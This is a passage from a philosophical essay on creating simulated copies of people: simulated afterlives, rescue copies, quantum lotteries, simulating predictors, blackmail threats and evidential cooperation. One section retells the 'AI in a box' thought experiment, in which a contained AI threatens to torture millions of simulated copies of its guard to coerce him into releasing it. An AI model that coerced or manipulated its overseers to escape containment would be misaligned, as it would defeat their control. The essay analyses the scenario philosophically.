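The strength of that reason depends on how much evidence our decision gives us about other civilisations. Another commenter accepted that it gives us some, but thought widespread enthusiasm for the plan would justify "at most a tiny increase" in our credence. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that civilisations like ours carry out such plans with k = 99, and our own commitment raises this to 2%. Our credence in an afterlife then rises by about one percentage point, but if we keep the commitment, we create 99 lives for each of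 ours. Thomas's doubts about whether creating simulations is evidence of being in one also apply here, because the simulated people are not copies of us and may never face our decision.

A third commenter compared the plan to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The commenter said that cooperating in the hope that the other prisoner will reason the same way "doesn't work". The author answered that most of the argument requires only that some people do act on such hopes. The author also saw a kind of golden rule in the plan, since we would treat the people we simulate as we want our own simulators to have treated us. However, somebody must be unsimulated, and if unsimulated people pay for the plan, they die without the afterlife they hoped for, even if their hope was reasonable.

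The promised length of the afterlife may also count against the plan. One commenter pointed out that if heavenly simulations were common, we should expect to find ourselves in heaven already. If k is 99 and each afterlife lasts a thousand lifetimes, only about one year in 991 belongs to an ordinary-looking life. If we treat the present moment as a random sample from all those years, the fact that we aren't in heaven is strong evidence against the plan's success, and a longer heaven makes that evidence stronger. A defender can reply that we should compare ourselves only with people who are still wondering whether there is an afterlife, which the formula k/(k + 1) already assumes.

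Other people might also build hells. The author replied that building more heavens would reduce the chance of ending up in hell, just as adding white marbles to an urn reduces the chance of drawing a black one. But if one simulated life in ten leads to hell, halving that proportion requires doubling the number of simulated lives. The new lives would all contain ordinary suffering, and creating them would not help the people in hell.

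### Why not start them in heaven?

If the simulators can create a heaven, they can let people begin their lives there. The earlier suffering is therefore as avoidable as the long-lived copies' hour of pain. One commenter made a similar point about plans to resurrect the dead in simulations, asking why anyone would put them back in "the same unsatisfactory world".

The contributor jacobcannell answered that future historians would have to simulate past lives to reconstruct the minds of the dead. This would at least give the suffering a purpose that benefits the sufferers. But the critic pointed out that fitting a mind to a few letters, photographs and memories would take many attempts. If each attempt were conscious and recovering somebody's grandfather took a thousand attempts, a thousand people would live through his misfortunes.

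In the original plan, the simulators inflict suffering only to make simulated lives pass for ordinary ones, so that people in their own situation can keep hoping. The pain is a means to those people's comfort, as the man's body is a means to the rescue in the footbridge case.

The simulators could try to be kinder by leaving the worst agonies out of the simulations. But then a person in that kind of agony could infer that she was not simulated and had no afterlife. To give hope to the people who suffer most, the simulators would have to create more people who suffer as much.

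Policy-level reasoning doesn't clearly require making the copies suffer. Suppose a self-interested woman chooses a policy before she knows what kind of life she will have. Simulating k people who start in heaven gives her the same k/(k + 1) chance of reaching it as simulating k people who suffer first, and it spares her the suffering. She has a reason to prefer the painful version only once she finds herself in an ordinary life. A defender could say that her policy should ignore people born in heaven because they never face her decision. The case for the painful version then depends on a narrow view of who is in her position.

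The post's author also suggested something much easier to defend, a law requiring a minimum period of afterlife for anyone who is simulated. If researchers were going to run simulations of human history anyway, the law would give the simulated people something good, and any hope it gave the rest of us would require no additional suffering. The author was unsure whether anyone should run such simulations at all, and presented the whole argument as an idea to test.

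### Rescuing someone from the next moment

Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, proposes a way to help people whose suffering may already be over, such as a girl who burned to death behind barred windows. A benevolent superintelligence would create copies of each sufferer as she would be a moment later, with the pain gone. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A later moment is a continuation of a person's present moment if it includes a memory of it. No physical connection between them is necessary.
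2. Without help, the next moment of someone in agony is another moment of agony.
3. A benevolent AI, perhaps in the distant future or another universe, creates M more next moments, in which she remembers the agony but no longer feels it.
4. She should think herself equally likely to find herself in any of the M + 1 moments.
5. She should therefore expect relief with probability M/(M + 1).

With a thousand copies, that probability is 99.9%. The AI then gives each copy a long and increasingly happy life. The original's agony continues, so the AI makes another thousand copies of her next moment, and repeats this for as long as she suffers.

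How morally bad the proposal is depends on whether the copies have to go through the agony themselves. In an earlier version, the forum post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, they did, because the AI copied the painful moment before relieving it. The post acknowledged that this would multiply the total suffering by a thousand, and suggested discounting pains as short as a tenth of a second. One commenter replied that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a second of it. Another said that the method seemed indistinguishable from torturing people at random.

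Turchin now says critics were right to reject that version. In the current one, the copies begin after the painful moment. If a woman is dying of cancer at midnight, the AI creates a thousand copies of her as she would be one second later, and each learns that she is cured. The copies all remember the pain but never felt it.

This removes most of the new suffering, but perhaps not all. Turchin expects ordinary human pain to stop instantly. In other cases, the pain may have to fade over several moments so that each copy is still recognisably the same person. Suppose an extreme pain fades evenly over ten seconds. A thousand copies would together endure the equivalent of 5,000 seconds of the full pain, or about 83 minutes, and the AI would have to repeat the procedure for the original's next moment. The AI would also need to treat any traumatic memories. Turchin mentions that the AI could instead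 copy the person just before the pain starts, but this helps less with someone already in a long ordeal.

### The person who is still in pain

A commenter on the earlier version objected that "the person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." Turchin answered that this is a problem only if identity depends on having a particular brain. If identity depends on memory instead, the relieved copies continue the woman's life as much as the woman in pain does.

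But the woman who remains in pain also continues that earlier moment of suffering. If her ordeal would have lasted an hour, someone will still go through the whole hour, however many copies the AI makes. She could have been 99.9% confident of relief at every moment, and she would have been disappointed each time. Usually she would not even have had the comfort of expecting relief, since most victims have never heard of the plan.

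Whether she has gained anything depends on how she should weigh her successors. If she should divide her concern equally among them, a thousand happy copies reduce the weight of the pain to 1/1,001. If she should identify fully with each of them, as some philosophers of fission believe, the pain matters to her as much as before, though she has also gained a thousand good futures.

An impartial agent who counts suffering has even less to gain, because the plan doesn't remove any moments of agony. Turchin accepts that a utilitarian who adds up welfare would see no reduction in suffering, but thinks such a theory misses what matters to the sufferer, which is how long her pain lasts. The forum critic replied that the AI might as well create new people with happy lives, since their resemblance to a past victim adds nothing. Turchin answered that relief is itself a great happiness, as when an angel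 tells a cancer patient that she is cured. Yet the AI could give new people the same happiness by making them falsely remember an illness, which suggests that without the theory of identity, the rescue is only an elaborate way of creating happy people.

Turchin doesn't claim certainty about that theory, but suggests that someone unsure about the philosophy might give the plan a 10% to 50% chance of working, which is better than the success rate of many cancer treatments. The comparison is fair for a self-interested patient with nothing to lose. It is less fair for whoever runs the machine, because a failed attempt, unlike a failed cancer treatment, would leave a thousand new people with memories of dying in agony.

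The plan also needs a great deal of cooperation. The AI can't know who suffered in the past, so it would have to generate minds at random and rescue every possible victim. Turchin assumes that everything possible exists somewhere, and imagines benevolent AIs in many universes each doing a random share of the work. Malevolent AIs could reverse the method by creating enough tormented copies of a happy person to make her expect torment. Turchin assumes that they would be far rarer than benevolent ones, but admits that one could still succeed by using all the resources of its universe on a single victim.

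On this theory, the copying offer amounts to the reverse method. A payer who accepts it should expect to find herself in agony with probability 10/11. She could reduce that to about 1% by ordering another 990 copies who spend the hour in comfort. If she is right about identity, this would make the offer much safer for her. But ten people would still be in severe pain for an hour, and she would be no more able to justify that to them than before.

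### Running history again with a better ending

A rescue simulation combines features of both plans. A future AI would simulate history up to a disaster and then prevent it, instead of starting the simulation at the moment of relief. Someone about to suffer the disaster could hope that she was in one of the simulations. But the copies would have to live through everything before the disaster, so preventing one accident might require repeating years of ordinary illness and grief.

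A person whom the disaster has already struck can't be in a simulation that prevents it, and the existence of such simulations doesn't change what happened to her. If there were 99 rescue simulations for each original history, only one in a hundred people in her position would come to harm. Suppose she starts with a credence of 50% that these simulations exist. On the self-sampling assumption, her credence should fall to about 1% once the disaster happens. On the self-indication assumption, her credence would first have risen to 99%, because the simulations would mean many more people in her position, and the disaster would bring it back to 50%.

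Such an AI might not think them worthwhile either, because it could use the same resources to create people who never come close to a disaster. Repeating a painful history is better only if there is special value in giving past victims, or people very like them, a different ending.

### Winning the lottery by copying the winner

A person might also try to use copies to change her own luck. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines doing this with a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins in some branch of the world. The player is a computer program, so an operator can pause her, copy her and merge the copies if they are still identical. She buys a ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning and has herself paused before the draw. If she loses, she wakes up without being copied, but if she wins, a trillion copies of her wake up, enjoy the news for ten seconds and merge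 back into one person.

The argument that this works has five steps:

1. A trillion copies of a mind have a trillion times as much experience as one.
2. A person should expect each possible next experience in proportion to how much of it there will be.
3. Winning has a weight of one billionth multiplied by a trillion, or 1,000. Losing has a weight of about 1. She should therefore be about 99.9% confident of seeing that she has won.
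4. Everyone who sees this will still have won after the copies merge.
5. So she should expect to be rich from then on.

Nobody else would notice anything unusual, because if a billion people tried the method, about one would win, as in any other lottery with those odds. Yudkowsky was reluctant to believe that temporary copies could give someone this private control over her luck, but he found every way of rejecting the idea uncomfortable.

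Bostrom suggested that she should expect to have won after five seconds, but to have lost after fifteen. This contradicts a basic rule of probability. If she is 99.9% confident that she has won at first, and certain that winners stay winners, she can't be almost certain that she will end up losing. If a payer accepted Bostrom's suggestion anyway, the copies would at best give her ten seconds of good fortune.

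Alternatively, we could deny that it makes sense for her to expect to be one future person rather than another. She would then have no more reason to expect to wake up tomorrow as herself than as Britney Spears, to use Yudkowsky's example. This would remove her motive for using the method, since she could have no selfish interest in which future person was rich. It would also mean that she had no selfish reason to avoid jumping off a cliff, which Yudkowsky could not accept.

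Quantum mechanics gives some reason to think the method fails. When a quantum branch splits, the new branches share the weight of the old one, so splitting into a trillion branches doesn't increase the total weight. If copying a program followed a similar rule, the player's chance of winning would remain one in a billion. But Yudkowsky could not see how such a rule would apply to computers, where an operator can freely add or remove processors.

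In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai asked how the same reasoning would apply to pain. If you know that you will be tortured in an hour, should you make as many untortured copies of yourself as you can, to reduce your expectation of torture? Wei Dai favoured updateless decision theory, in which you choose the policy that leads to the overall pattern of events you prefer, without using such expectations. Someone is tortured in every available pattern, so the copies don't help if you want as little torture as possible, but they help a great deal if you want your successors to be well off on average. The theory doesn't determine which of these you should want, and much of what people want concerns what they will experience next. When asked about the puzzle twelve years later, Wei Dai knew of no significant progress on it.

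### When the temporary copies are in pain

The method causes no suffering in the lottery case, because the winners enjoy their ten seconds, but it would if the copies were in pain. Suppose a woman who exists as a computer program has a fault that will leave her disabled. A repair has a one in a hundred chance of success, depending on a quantum event, and she will wake in severe pain for ten seconds whether or not it works. If it works, the operator wakes 9,900 copies of her for those ten seconds and then merges them.

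The lottery reasoning now gives success a weight of 99 and failure a weight of 0.99, so she should be 99% confident of waking up repaired. But when the repair succeeds, the copies suffer for a total of 27.5 hours instead of ten seconds. About one in a hundred patients who pay for this will recover, the same as without the copies.

She might reply that the copies are exact duplicates, so under Unification they share a single pain. But then they also share a single experience of success, and her confidence should go back to 1%. To keep the benefit, she could say that there are 9,900 experiences but that repeating an identical pain doesn't make the world any worse. She would then be counting every copy when she estimates her chances but not when she considers what she has done to them.

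Yudkowsky points out that a believer in Unification might be able to restore the effect by giving each copy a slightly different experience. Each might see a different shade of colour, for example, and then forget it so that the copies could still merge. Their experiences of success would then count separately, but their pain would also count separately.

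## Do predictors, threats and distant agents change the answer?

People might also make copies of someone to predict her choices or to pressure her. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could work by running a copy of the chooser, and a blackmailer could threaten to torture copies of his victim unless she pays.

### When the predictor simulates the chooser

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could reach about 80% accuracy just by collecting statistics on people who resemble the chooser. But 99.99% accuracy, say, would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts and of the room she is in. Neal assumes such a simulation would be conscious. It would think about the boxes, choose, and presumably cease to exist soon after. Nobody thinking about the boxes could tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation.

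If she is the real chooser, leaving the transparent box behind costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real chooser's opaque box. Neal gives the two possibilities equal odds and assumes that the simulation wants the real chooser to do well. For a causal decision theorist, the advantage of taking one box is then

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

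She should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% sure that she is real. Evidential theorists also take one box, so the two theories no longer conflict.

Evidential and causal theory conflict again if the simulation cares only about itself. A simulation's choice can't affect its own fate, so Neal says that a chooser with this attitude should decide as if she were real. Evidential theory then recommends one box and causal theory recommends two. Neal finds the attitude "bizarre" and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who resemble her, would have no reason to care about her future self.

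An egoist can answer that her future self will develop from her present one and remember what she is doing now. The real chooser doesn't develop from the simulation and will never remember being it. So Neal's argument may persuade people who care about anyone sufficiently like themselves, but it doesn't show that the egoist contradicts herself.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. The chooser does best by using a randomising device that selects one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns her an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal concludes that we shouldn't treat the real and simulated choosers as one person who must choose alike. If they are separate people, the predictor has created three short-lived minds instead of one.

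### What does a predictor owe the minds it simulates?

Neal asks what the chooser should do, not whether the predictor may create the simulations. A simulation suffers very little if it only thinks about money for a few minutes and then stops. But to predict whether a spy would talk under torture, a predictor may have to torture a simulation of the spy. Anyone who hires a predictor to do this is paying to create a suffering copy of the spy.

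If a method that creates no minds is accurate enough, a predictor should therefore use it. Statistics would be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem, since evidential decision theory recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. If the prediction requires a simulation, the predictor can often stop the simulation as soon as it has the answer, before anything painful happens. It could also save the simulated person and let her go on living somewhere pleasant.

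Getting consent is harder for the predictor. If it tells the simulation that it is a simulation and asks for permission, the simulation is no longer in the real chooser's situation, which spoils the forecast. The predictor can ask the real chooser beforehand, but if the simulation will suffer, her agreement isn't enough, because she can't waive the simulation's right to make the predictor stop.

Prediction can also change whether someone should accept the copying offer itself. The impartial payer described earlier would give her $900 gain to a hospital that prevents an hour of severe pain for every $100. She should refuse, because accepting causes ten hours of pain and prevents only nine. Now suppose a patron will give the hospital $1 million if he predicts that she will accept. He predicts her answer by simulating her up to the moment she gives it.

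If she is the simulation, accepting causes a gift that prevents 10,000 hours of pain. If she is real, accepting adds one hour of pain on balance. At even odds, a causal theorist should accept. If the patron only judged her character, her choice would come too late to influence him, so a causal theorist should refuse. An evidential theorist should still accept if the patron's judgment was reliable. In both cases the ten copies still suffer, and the patron could have given the money without asking anyone to hurt them.

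### The AI in the box

The standard example of a threat against copies is Armstrong's post *The AI in a box boxes you*, which LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* dates to February 2010. A guard called Dave talks through a text terminal to an AI that can't escape unless he releases it. The AI says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him, each starting in the situation he was in five minutes ago. It says each copy that also refuses will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

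Dave might give in to the threat out of concern for the copies or out of fear that he is one. The letter to Dr. Evil raises a similar fear, except that here the copies exist only if the original refuses. If Dave expects to release the AI, he can infer that there are no copies, so he is the original and has nothing to fear from refusing. If he expects to refuse, he is almost certainly a copy, and he can save himself only by agreeing to release the AI. If Dave is a self-interested causal theorist, each expectation gives him a reason to do the opposite.

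Dave might doubt that an AI could copy his mind accurately after a short conversation. That is a good reason to doubt the threat, but it doesn't prove that he is the original, because a crude copy might not realise that the AI had invented its memories.

One suggested defence is for Dave to promise to create far more copies later, who will face the same threat, refuse, and receive a reward. If he expects to keep the promise, he can refuse with less fear for himself. But he would have to put all the new copies through a frightening conversation, and creating them would not help the millions the AI tortured.

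### Paying to prevent copies

Someone who pays a ransom to try to stop a blackmailer from creating minds that suffer is in a very different moral position from someone who accepts the copying offer. The objections to creating and using those minds apply to the blackmailer, not to the person who pays.

Considered on its own, paying the ransom can be a cheap way to prevent suffering. If a blackmailer demands $100 and will otherwise create ten copies who suffer for an hour each, paying prevents pain for $10 an hour, a tenth of what the hospital charges. An impartial agent who knew that nobody would make such a threat again should pay.

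A blackmailer who only wants money has no reason to threaten someone he knows will never pay, since the threat would take some effort and bring in nothing. A person known to refuse may therefore receive far fewer threats than a person known to pay, and this can outweigh the harm when someone does carry out a threat against her.

She needs less deterrence to justify refusing when the ransom is larger. Each $100 she pays could have prevented an hour of pain at the hospital, while each carried-out threat causes ten hours. So at $100, refusing leads to less pain only if fewer than one threat is carried out for every ten ransoms she would otherwise have paid. But a blackmailer who knows her values knows she would pay up to $1,000 to prevent ten hours of pain. If he demands $950, refusing is better as long as it reduces the number of threats by more than 5%. Her case for never paying therefore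 gets stronger as blackmailers judge more accurately what she will pay.

A policy of refusal can fail in several ways:

* The blackmailer may not know about the policy, or may not believe it.
* He may have committed himself to threatening everyone, whatever their policies. Each side then has a reason to commit itself first, and if both do, the copies suffer and nobody gains.
* He may want to hurt the copies anyway. Her refusal then removes no motive, and paying him to stop is more like buying out a cruel business.
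* He may carry out a threat against her to frighten other people who do pay.

It can be hard to tell these cases apart, since a blackmailer who wants money would do well to pretend that he enjoys cruelty.

A policy of refusing to pay should work best against a blackmailer who simulates his target before deciding whether to threaten her. Suppose he runs one simulation and makes the real threat only if the simulated woman says she would pay $100. If the target is the kind of person who refuses, only her simulation hears the threat. The simulated woman can therefore infer that she is the simulation and that refusing will protect the real woman.

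If she is the kind of person who pays, both the simulation and the real woman hear the threat, so she has even odds of being either. If she is the simulation, refusing would save the real woman $100, equivalent to one hour of pain. If she is real, refusing would be worse on balance by the equivalent of nine hours of pain. An impartial causal theorist with a habit of paying should therefore go on paying. A habit of refusing also gives her reason to continue it, but nobody threatens a woman who refuses, so refusing is clearly the better policy. If the ransom is above $500, an impartial causal theorist should refuse even if she expected to pay.

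### Could it be permissible to carry out the threat?

Once the target has refused, torturing the copies can't change her answer. The blackmailer could only hope that it will make people believe his next threat. If he tortures the copies inside a sealed computer that nobody can check, it will be no more convincing than falsely claiming he did. If he lets people check, he is using the copies' pain to send a message, which is a clear case of using people as a means.

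A threat made for a good cause is harder to judge. Suppose a rebel threatens to torture ten copies of a dictator for an hour each unless he releases a thousand prisoners. He refuses, and she believes that unless she carries out the threat, other dictators will ignore her and a hundred hours of torture will follow in their prisons. A utilitarian would have to say that she should carry it out if her belief is correct and she has no better option.

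She probably has better options. She could have staked something of her own, such as a large sum of money that she would forfeit if she backed down. The copies also have a strong complaint against her. They may remember refusing to free the prisoners, and may be as cruel as the dictator, but they have no prisoners to free. Torturing them punishes people who can't meet her demand in order to influence the dictator.

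The rebel might instead have built a machine to carry out the threat automatically, hoping that the dictator would give in. If she thought he had a one in a hundred chance of refusing, the expected pain was only six minutes. Making the threat could then be easier to justify than carrying it out by hand, since she might have expected nobody to suffer. But if she can still switch the machine off after he refuses, she faces the same decision as before.

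### The Evidentialist's Wager

Other people who face the same choice might also matter, even if they are too far away to affect the payer or learn what she does. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem about saving lives. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a highly reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and none otherwise.

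| | Cure in both boxes | Cure in box A only |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Ten lives | None |
| Take both boxes | Eleven lives | One life |

As in the original problem, causal theory favours taking both boxes, which here saves one more life, and evidential theory favours taking only box B. If the predictor is practically perfect, the expected number of lives saved under evidential theory is nine higher for taking only box B than for taking both.

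The wager has three premises. First, nobody should be certain that causal theory is right, since competent experts disagree. Second, the universe is probably so large that many similar agents face similar choices. If their choices match hers, taking one box is evidence that they all save more lives, but it doesn't cause them to. With K such agents, including herself, the evidential advantage is 9K lives, while the causal advantage of taking both boxes is still one life. Third, someone unsure which of two theories is right should give extra weight to the one on which more is at stake.

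Suppose she is 95% confident in causal theory. Taking one box then has the greater weighted advantage if

0.05 × 9K > 0.95 × 1

so three matching agents are enough. This calculation assumes that a life has the same value under both theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend that assumption on the grounds that the theories disagree about probabilities, not about how good the outcomes are.

MacAskill and colleagues support the third premise with a case in which the transparent box contains only a stick of gum and the opaque box may contain a million doses. Even people who lean towards causal decision theory may be willing to leave the gum. But someone who is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about how to hedge between them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

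### Why correlation usually leaves the answer alone

In the informed version of the copying offer, suppose K impartial agents all choose alike. Each gains b for the world by accepting, and creates N copies who each suffer a harm of h. If they all accept, the total is

K(b − hN)

Whether this is positive depends only on b − hN, which a causal theorist would also calculate for her own choice, so correlation makes the decision more important without changing the verdict. If the hospital charges $100 an hour, b is 9 and hN is 10, so one agent who accepts adds a net hour of pain, and a billion who accept add a billion hours. If it charges $50 an hour, b is 18, so one agent who accepts prevents a net eight hours of pain, and a billion prevent eight billion hours.

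The verdict is also the same if the correlation is weak. Suppose her accepting raises by d the probability that each of the others accepts. The expected difference is then (1 + (K − 1)d) × (b − hN), which has the same sign as b − hN unless the others tend to do the opposite of what she does. Causal and evidential theory therefore agree here, so the wager adds nothing. It matters where they disagree, as they do about the patron who judges character. On causal theory, one hour of pain counts against accepting, while on evidential theory, a gift that prevents 10,000 hours of pain counts in favour of it.

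### Agents with different payoffs

The sign can change if the agents' payoffs differ. Suppose one payer's hospital charges $100 an hour, while 99 distant payers can prevent an hour for $10. Accepting is worth −1 for her and 80 for each of them, for a total of 7,919, so under evidential theory it seems she should accept.

But if all 100 know their own prices and accept only when they would do more good than harm, she should refuse and the others should accept. Her refusal is no evidence that they refuse. The sum applies only if they would all make the same choice despite knowing that their payoffs differ. If none of them knew her own price, a causal theorist who thought she was equally likely to be any of the 100 would also accept.

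Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, describes agents who might make the same choice but get different results from it. Tomasik uses "copy" for any physical structure whose decision-making mirrors yours, even in different surroundings. If many copies exist in short-lived simulations, a deed that helps someone immediately does so many times over, whereas one meant to help the distant future may succeed only in the few worlds that last. In the paper's rough calculation, the far future still comes out several orders of magnitude ahead.

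The same difference in timing could count against the copying offer. The copies suffer at once, but the hospital may need months to put the money to use. At $50 an hour, accepting prevents eight hours of pain on balance in a lasting world. In a simulation that ends next week, accepting could cause ten hours and prevent none. If a share s of the matching agents live in such simulations, the average result is

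8(1 − s) − 10s = 8 − 18s

which is negative once s exceeds about 44%. This holds only if the simulators model the suffering copies in enough detail for them to feel anything.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a more troubling kind of correlated agent. In their example, an agent can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A holds $10,000 for charity. Box B holds $20,000 for charity if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that she would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Her evil twin faces the same choice and always chooses as she does, but his winnings go to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The amounts in his boxes are half as large as hers, which cuts the evidential advantage of taking only box B from $9,600 to $4,800. If his amounts were twice as large as hers, she should take both boxes.

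In the copying offer, even a twin with equal amounts can reverse the verdict. At $50 per hour of pain, her gift prevents 18 hours and his causes 18. The gifts cancel out, but each set of copies still suffers for ten hours, so a choice that would have prevented eight hours of pain on balance now adds twenty.

### Trading with agents who will never meet

Correlated choices can also benefit agents who want different things. According to LessWrong's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the universe may contain many agents very similar to us, and by doing what is good for them we learn that they do what is good for us. Each agent does something for the others' values, without exchanging messages or promises, because her own choice is evidence about what the others choose. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017.

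Suppose some distant agents value large numbers of minds, even unhappy ones. If an impartial payer with the $100 hospital accepts the copying offer, she makes the world worse by one hour of pain, but she also gives those agents something they want. If her acceptance is evidence that they will prevent five hours of pain where they live, then under evidential theory she should accept, even though b − hN is negative.

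Neal rejects this kind of reasoning. In one of Neal's examples, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a $1 million payment to the other, and each can cancel it to take $1,000 for herself. Under evidential theory, Alice should leave the payment alone if doing so raises the probability that Sue does too by more than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with cancelling. Neal replies that, whatever makes the two women alike, cancelling leaves Alice $1,000 better off. A causal theorist can say the same about distant agents, so she should leave them out of her calculation unless the wager persuades her.

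A self-interested payer has no reason to join the trade, even if she accepts evidential decision theory, because the distant agents can never affect her. The trade only helps people who care about what happens far away.

Such agents have some reason to agree to a rule against creating suffering. Many of them probably evolved to avoid harm, and may feel something like pain. Few are likely to value others' agony for its own sake, and refusing the copying offer costs only $900. The rule is also simple enough for very different agents to arrive at independently, which matters because they can't negotiate. But some agents may feel nothing, and some may find suffering minds useful as workers. We have no way of knowing how many there are of either kind.

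An impartial payer who already thinks the offer does more harm than good gives up nothing by refusing. Her refusal shows that people with her values refuse, but it is weak evidence of what agents who would profit from creating suffering would do. Her refusal is better evidence of a trade if she would otherwise have accepted and refuses only for the sake of other agents' values. But if she would have accepted because the money prevents more pain than it causes, agents who want less suffering would not want her to refuse. They would have reason to seek a narrower rule that forbids creating suffering for ordinary gains but allows it when doing so prevents more suffering.
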